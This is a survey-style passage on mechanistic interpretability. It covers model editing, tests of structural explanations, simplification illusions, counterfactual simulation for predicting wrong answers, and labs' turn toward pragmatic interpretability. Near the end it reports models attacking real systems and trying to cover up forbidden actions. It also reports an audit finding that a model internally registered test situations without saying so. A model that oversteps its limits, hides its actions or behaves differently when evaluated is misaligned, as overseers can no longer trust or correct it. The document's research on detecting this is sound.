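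Editing a finished model usually takes the least work, and researchers can do it after they notice the failure. They need to find components that are responsible for the failure and little else, as Marks and colleagues did with SHIFT. *Patterning in Practice* cites a method that suppresses formatting features in reward models without any retraining. The method's best result was a gain of 13.2 points on hard comparisons, about the same as patterning's 14.2, although in a different model. Based on these results, the much greater work of patterning is hard to justify for a known bias with an identifiable feature.

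Broad misalignment seems harder to edit out after training. The honesty vector in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, for example, removed less than half of a model's misaligned answers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their training penalty gave a better trade-off than steering the finished model. This is probably because fine-tuning had already changed many parts of the model, and an edit reaches only some of them.

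All these approaches work best when someone already suspects a particular failure. Some recent work tries to reduce this dependence. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the unwanted direction from the weight changes, without labelled examples of the concept. It then prevents training from relying on the spurious correlation but leaves the concept available to the model. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* uses a dataset of human preferences to predict which behaviours training will strengthen or weaken, and traces them to the examples responsible. A person still has to decide which of those behaviours are unwanted.

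## Testing whether a structural explanation is right

An intervention can work even if the explanation behind it is partly wrong, so a successful test may confirm only part of the explanation. For example, Wang and Murfet's almost-equal strings changed the bracket networks' behaviour in the predicted direction, but not for the predicted reason.

### Four standards

A structural explanation can meet four standards. It can fit behaviour that researchers have observed. It can correctly predict what happens when they change the component it identifies. It can predict behaviour on inputs unlike those they used to develop it. And it can outperform a simple method that ignores the network's internals, such as checking the model's confidence or running a few behavioural tests.

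An explanation can meet one standard without meeting the others. Some attention heads in the bracket networks predict that a network will follow a rule, yet they help to suppress that rule, so they forecast the behaviour without causing it. The geometric markers for ImageNet classifiers usually forecast transfer correctly, but they did only slightly better than always choosing the less accurate weights.

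Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models if its claims met three scientific requirements. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism across runs and after changes to the inputs. And it should be predictive, which means specifying what will happen under conditions that nobody has tried. They grade four families of methods:

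| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are networks that must reach their answers through concepts labelled by experts. Autoencoders get a low grade because there is evidence that the features they find depend on their training data. In one case, a feature for refusing requests, found in chat-formatted text, did not carry over to web text.

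These are broad judgements, and the one for attention seems too harsh. Li and colleagues used attention heads to make a prediction that could have failed, and it held up moderately well on held-out networks. The table also has no row for patching or ablation, and the three requirements do not include outperforming a method that needs little compute.

### Explanations that hold only on familiar inputs

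Researchers often simplify a network to understand it, for example by reducing its activations to a few dimensions that they can plot. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that one can also run the simplified network and check whether it still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs.

Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 bracket strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. To choose the right type of closing bracket, the second layer compares a vector for the current position with a vector for each earlier bracket and attends most to the best match. The researchers kept only the dimensions in which these vectors varied most.

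The simplified network, with only four dimensions, matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified network often gave different answers, so anyone relying on the simplification would have wrongly predicted that the original would fail.

Another simplification led to the opposite mistake. The team made the second layer attend only to the best match, instead of spreading some attention over other brackets. This version matched the original on every test except strings nested more deeply than those in training. On these, the original got about 75% right and the simplified network did slightly better, so it would have overstated the original's accuracy.

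The four-dimensional version seems to fail because it keeps only coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. Choosing dimensions by how much they vary tends to discard features that account for little of the variation among familiar inputs, even though such features can determine the answer on unfamiliar ones. Friedman and colleagues mention a similar problem in neuroscience. Some retinal cells respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, so researchers who showed animals nothing but simple bars and grids could not have discovered what those cells do.

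The team also trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplifying attention heads again changed more predictions in the unfamiliar languages than in Java, especially for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier. When they simplified one head that seems to be an induction head, 75% of the predictions for repeated words stayed the same in Java, but as few as 61% did in the other languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no such gap, so an explanation can hold for one kind of unfamiliar input and fail for another.

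Fitting the simplification to unusual inputs as well might reduce the problem, but a researcher needs those inputs first. The models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit would cause larger gaps. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, a November 2026 survey by Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, still lists poor performance when the data shifts as the main limitation of mechanistic methods.

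### Many explanations for one network

Even on familiar inputs, an explanation that passes every test may have many rivals that pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to list all the candidates. Their main example computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are several ways to build this from simpler steps, such as

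(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

The network had two hidden layers with three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible part of it as a separate network and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logical steps, and found about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could carry out their steps. To test a match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, they copied activations from one input to another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. The share of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 matches with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm. Perfect scores therefore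 did not show which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit readings grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches grew from 8 to 3,700. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

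XOR may exaggerate the problem. Apart from some added noise, the network receives only four different inputs, so an explanation has very little to fit. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A language model handles far more varied inputs, which could rule out many rival explanations, but it also has far more components. Nobody can list all the circuits in such a model, and Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

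One response is that an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps people predict and control the model. This works if competing explanations agree wherever the model will be used. But explanations that agree on familiar inputs can disagree on others, so they are underspecified in the same way as networks.

Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, which requires a gender for "the doctor". One neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. In the training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model is biased, or it might detect men, in which case the model is expressing a gender stated in the sentence. Ablating the neuron on familiar sentences cannot show which it detects, because the result would be the same either way. Ablating it on a sentence about a female doctor, or about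 a man with another job, could distinguish the two.

A related dispute concerns distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that finds the part of activation space where a network stores a given variable. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that such methods can create an illusion, because copying activations there may change the output through a dormant pathway that the network does not normally use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their examples. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu, Geiger and colleagues also argued that the explanations remain useful for prediction and control. A dormant pathway would matter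 most for forecasting if unusual inputs activated it.

### Forecasting which answers will be wrong

The best evidence that causal explanations help with forecasting comes from a study that used DAS, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried to predict which of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers would be wrong after a change in the prompt. They used five tasks whose mechanisms earlier research had fully or partly worked out.

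In one task, the model completes sentences such as "Ann and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to". The right answer is Ann. The known mechanism computes whether the right name came first or second, and then retrieves the name at that position.

Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model used this mechanism. Suppose a new sentence is about Carla and Diego, and the model answers Carla, the first name. The researchers copy the part of the activation that should contain the position into sentences that the model is known to complete correctly. If that part really says "first", each of these sentences should now end with its own first name. The score is

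score = sentences that end with the predicted name / sentences tried

A low score suggests that the model reached its answer in some unusual way, so the answer is less likely to be right.

Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence in its answer, and with a probe trained on the activations at the last token of the prompt to tell correct answers from wrong ones. They then changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the answers. The table gives some of the results for the best version of each method. Each number is the probability that the method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

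| Task | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing sentences with a name | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| The same, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Judging whether a price is within a range | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| The same, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Recalling facts | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.924 |
| The same, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
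| Multiple-choice exam questions | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| The same, with distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

The probe was the best method for ordinary prices, but it did little better than chance when the currency format changed, because it had itself learned something that did not generalise. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

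On the exam questions, the causal methods had no clear advantage over confidence. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions cover subjects from law to algebra and share little except their format, so researchers have only a very incomplete account of the mechanism. This suggests that forecast quality depends on how well researchers understand the task.

The study also shows that an explanation can pass the intervention test and still be poor at predicting wrong answers. In general, the better a located variable predicted the effects of interventions, the better it predicted wrong answers. But some variables in early layers had strong causal effects and predicted wrong answers poorly on altered prompts. The model probably computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right, so they carry little information about errors.

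Unlike the probe, counterfactual simulation needs no examples of wrong answers, which helps when failures are rare or have not happened yet. However, it takes several extra runs of the model for each answer. It also has to be applied to each input, so it can flag an answer as possibly wrong but cannot list in advance the inputs that the model will get wrong.

Counterfactual simulation has a more basic limit when a network fails by following the wrong rule. The method detects departures from a mechanism that normally gives correct answers. When the CoinRun agent runs past the coin, it is presumably using the same mechanism as in training, so the method would detect nothing unusual.

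### When failures are rare

Huang and colleagues tested their methods on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. This is a fair way to compare methods, but in practice a warning would be false more often than in the test, because the model still got 91% of the price questions right with a different currency format.

The same applies to markers that flag whole models. Suppose 10% of models will fail, and a marker catches 80% of the failures but also flags 20% of the good models. For 1,000 models, this gives

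| | Will fail | Will not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 flagged models, or about 31%, will fail. In general, if p is the share of models that fail, s the share of failures caught and f the share of good models flagged by mistake,

share of flagged models that fail = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

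With the same marker, this share would be 80% if half of all models failed, and about 4% if one in a hundred did.

The marker is still useful for deciding which models to examine. A flagged model is about three times as likely to fail as the average model and over eleven times as likely as an unflagged one. But a flag alone would be a poor reason to discard a model, and 20 failures would go unflagged. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more failures. If the marker's values follow a bell curve in both groups, a threshold that cuts the false-alarm rate to 5% would catch only about half of the failures, and about 53% of the flagged models would fail.

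On the same assumption, this marker would rank a failing model above a good one about 88% of the time. Ranking the bracket networks by their attention heads was right 73% of the time for unfamiliar training settings, so the invented marker would separate failing models from good ones better than some real markers do.

Estimates of s also tend to be imprecise, because researchers seldom have many failed models to test. If a marker detects eight of ten known failures, the 95% confidence interval for s runs from about 44% to 97%.

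### Questions to ask about a claim

These results suggest some questions for anyone who reads that an internal structure explains or predicts a failure:

1. Did the researchers say beforehand what result would count against the explanation? After the fact, it is easy to find a structure that fits.
2. Is there a rival explanation that fits the same data, and did they test an input or intervention on which the two disagree?
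3. Did changing the component have the predicted effect on new examples, and did changing random components of the same size have less?
4. Did they test the forecast on inputs or models that differ systematically from those they used to develop it?
5. Does the forecast beat the model's confidence, its training settings or a handful of behavioural tests?
6. How common is the failure in practice, and what share of the flagged cases would really fail?

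Few studies can answer all of these questions, and not every use requires all the answers. A developer who only wants to remove a known shortcut can mostly rely on the third question and a check for side effects. Someone who wants to approve a model for untested situations needs good answers to the fourth and sixth.

### How much understanding to aim for

Researchers disagree about whether meeting these standards requires a complete account of how a network works. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has largely given up on that goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. The team measures its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real problem and give quick feedback. In an interview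 summarised by Wiblin, Nanda said the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead and that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

Nanda and colleagues make comparison with simple methods part of their work. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only if these fail. They allow curiosity-driven research, but advise setting a time limit and then checking the results on a proxy task.

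Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. For years, it had mainly tried to understand models' mechanisms fully by breaking them into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities are to detect misalignment that a model does not put into words, to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and to study how models think and generalise.

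Part of the reason is that developers can rely less on reading what models write. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Models have also misbehaved, for instance by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to those decisions. So although Anthropic no longer demands a complete account, it still wants to understand causes and to anticipate how training will shape a model's behaviour.

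Natural language autoencoders are one of the newer methods. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used these descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The team confirmed these findings with independent methods. In a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the baselines.

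*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* uses the same method as an example of what can go wrong, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the model that writes the descriptions can make things up. The essay argues more broadly that interpretability has extra overhead and must compete with methods that don't, so the work that survives is whatever scores well on the chosen metric, whether or not it leads to understanding.

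This criticism is partly right for generalisation failures, because researchers have to think of a proxy task and may not foresee the failures that matter most. Still, without this kind of comparison, they can easily mistake an appealing explanation for a useful one, as the work on simplified models shows. Confirming findings by independent methods, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, partly helps, but only with the findings that someone checks.

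Others defend the original goal. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is almost impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to do so. This is a fair point about science in general, but it gives no reason to expect a breakthrough in this field, let alone one soon enough to matter.

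*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points instead to several lines of research that could still lead to a full account, including training models with sparse circuits, tracing circuits in frontier models somewhat less rigorously, and using singular learning theory to explain generalisation. Cammarata is even more optimistic, arguing that if neurons are already readable, researchers can use large numbers of AI agents to test explanations directly on the network.

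Readable neurons would weaken the case against complete reverse-engineering, much of which is that it takes too much work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. But testingthewaters notes that outsiders cannot tell whether the techniques work on the leading laboratories' own models, whose designs are secret. Readable neurons would also make it easier to produce explanations, including wrong ones that fit the evidence, so testing them on unfamiliar inputs would matter even more.
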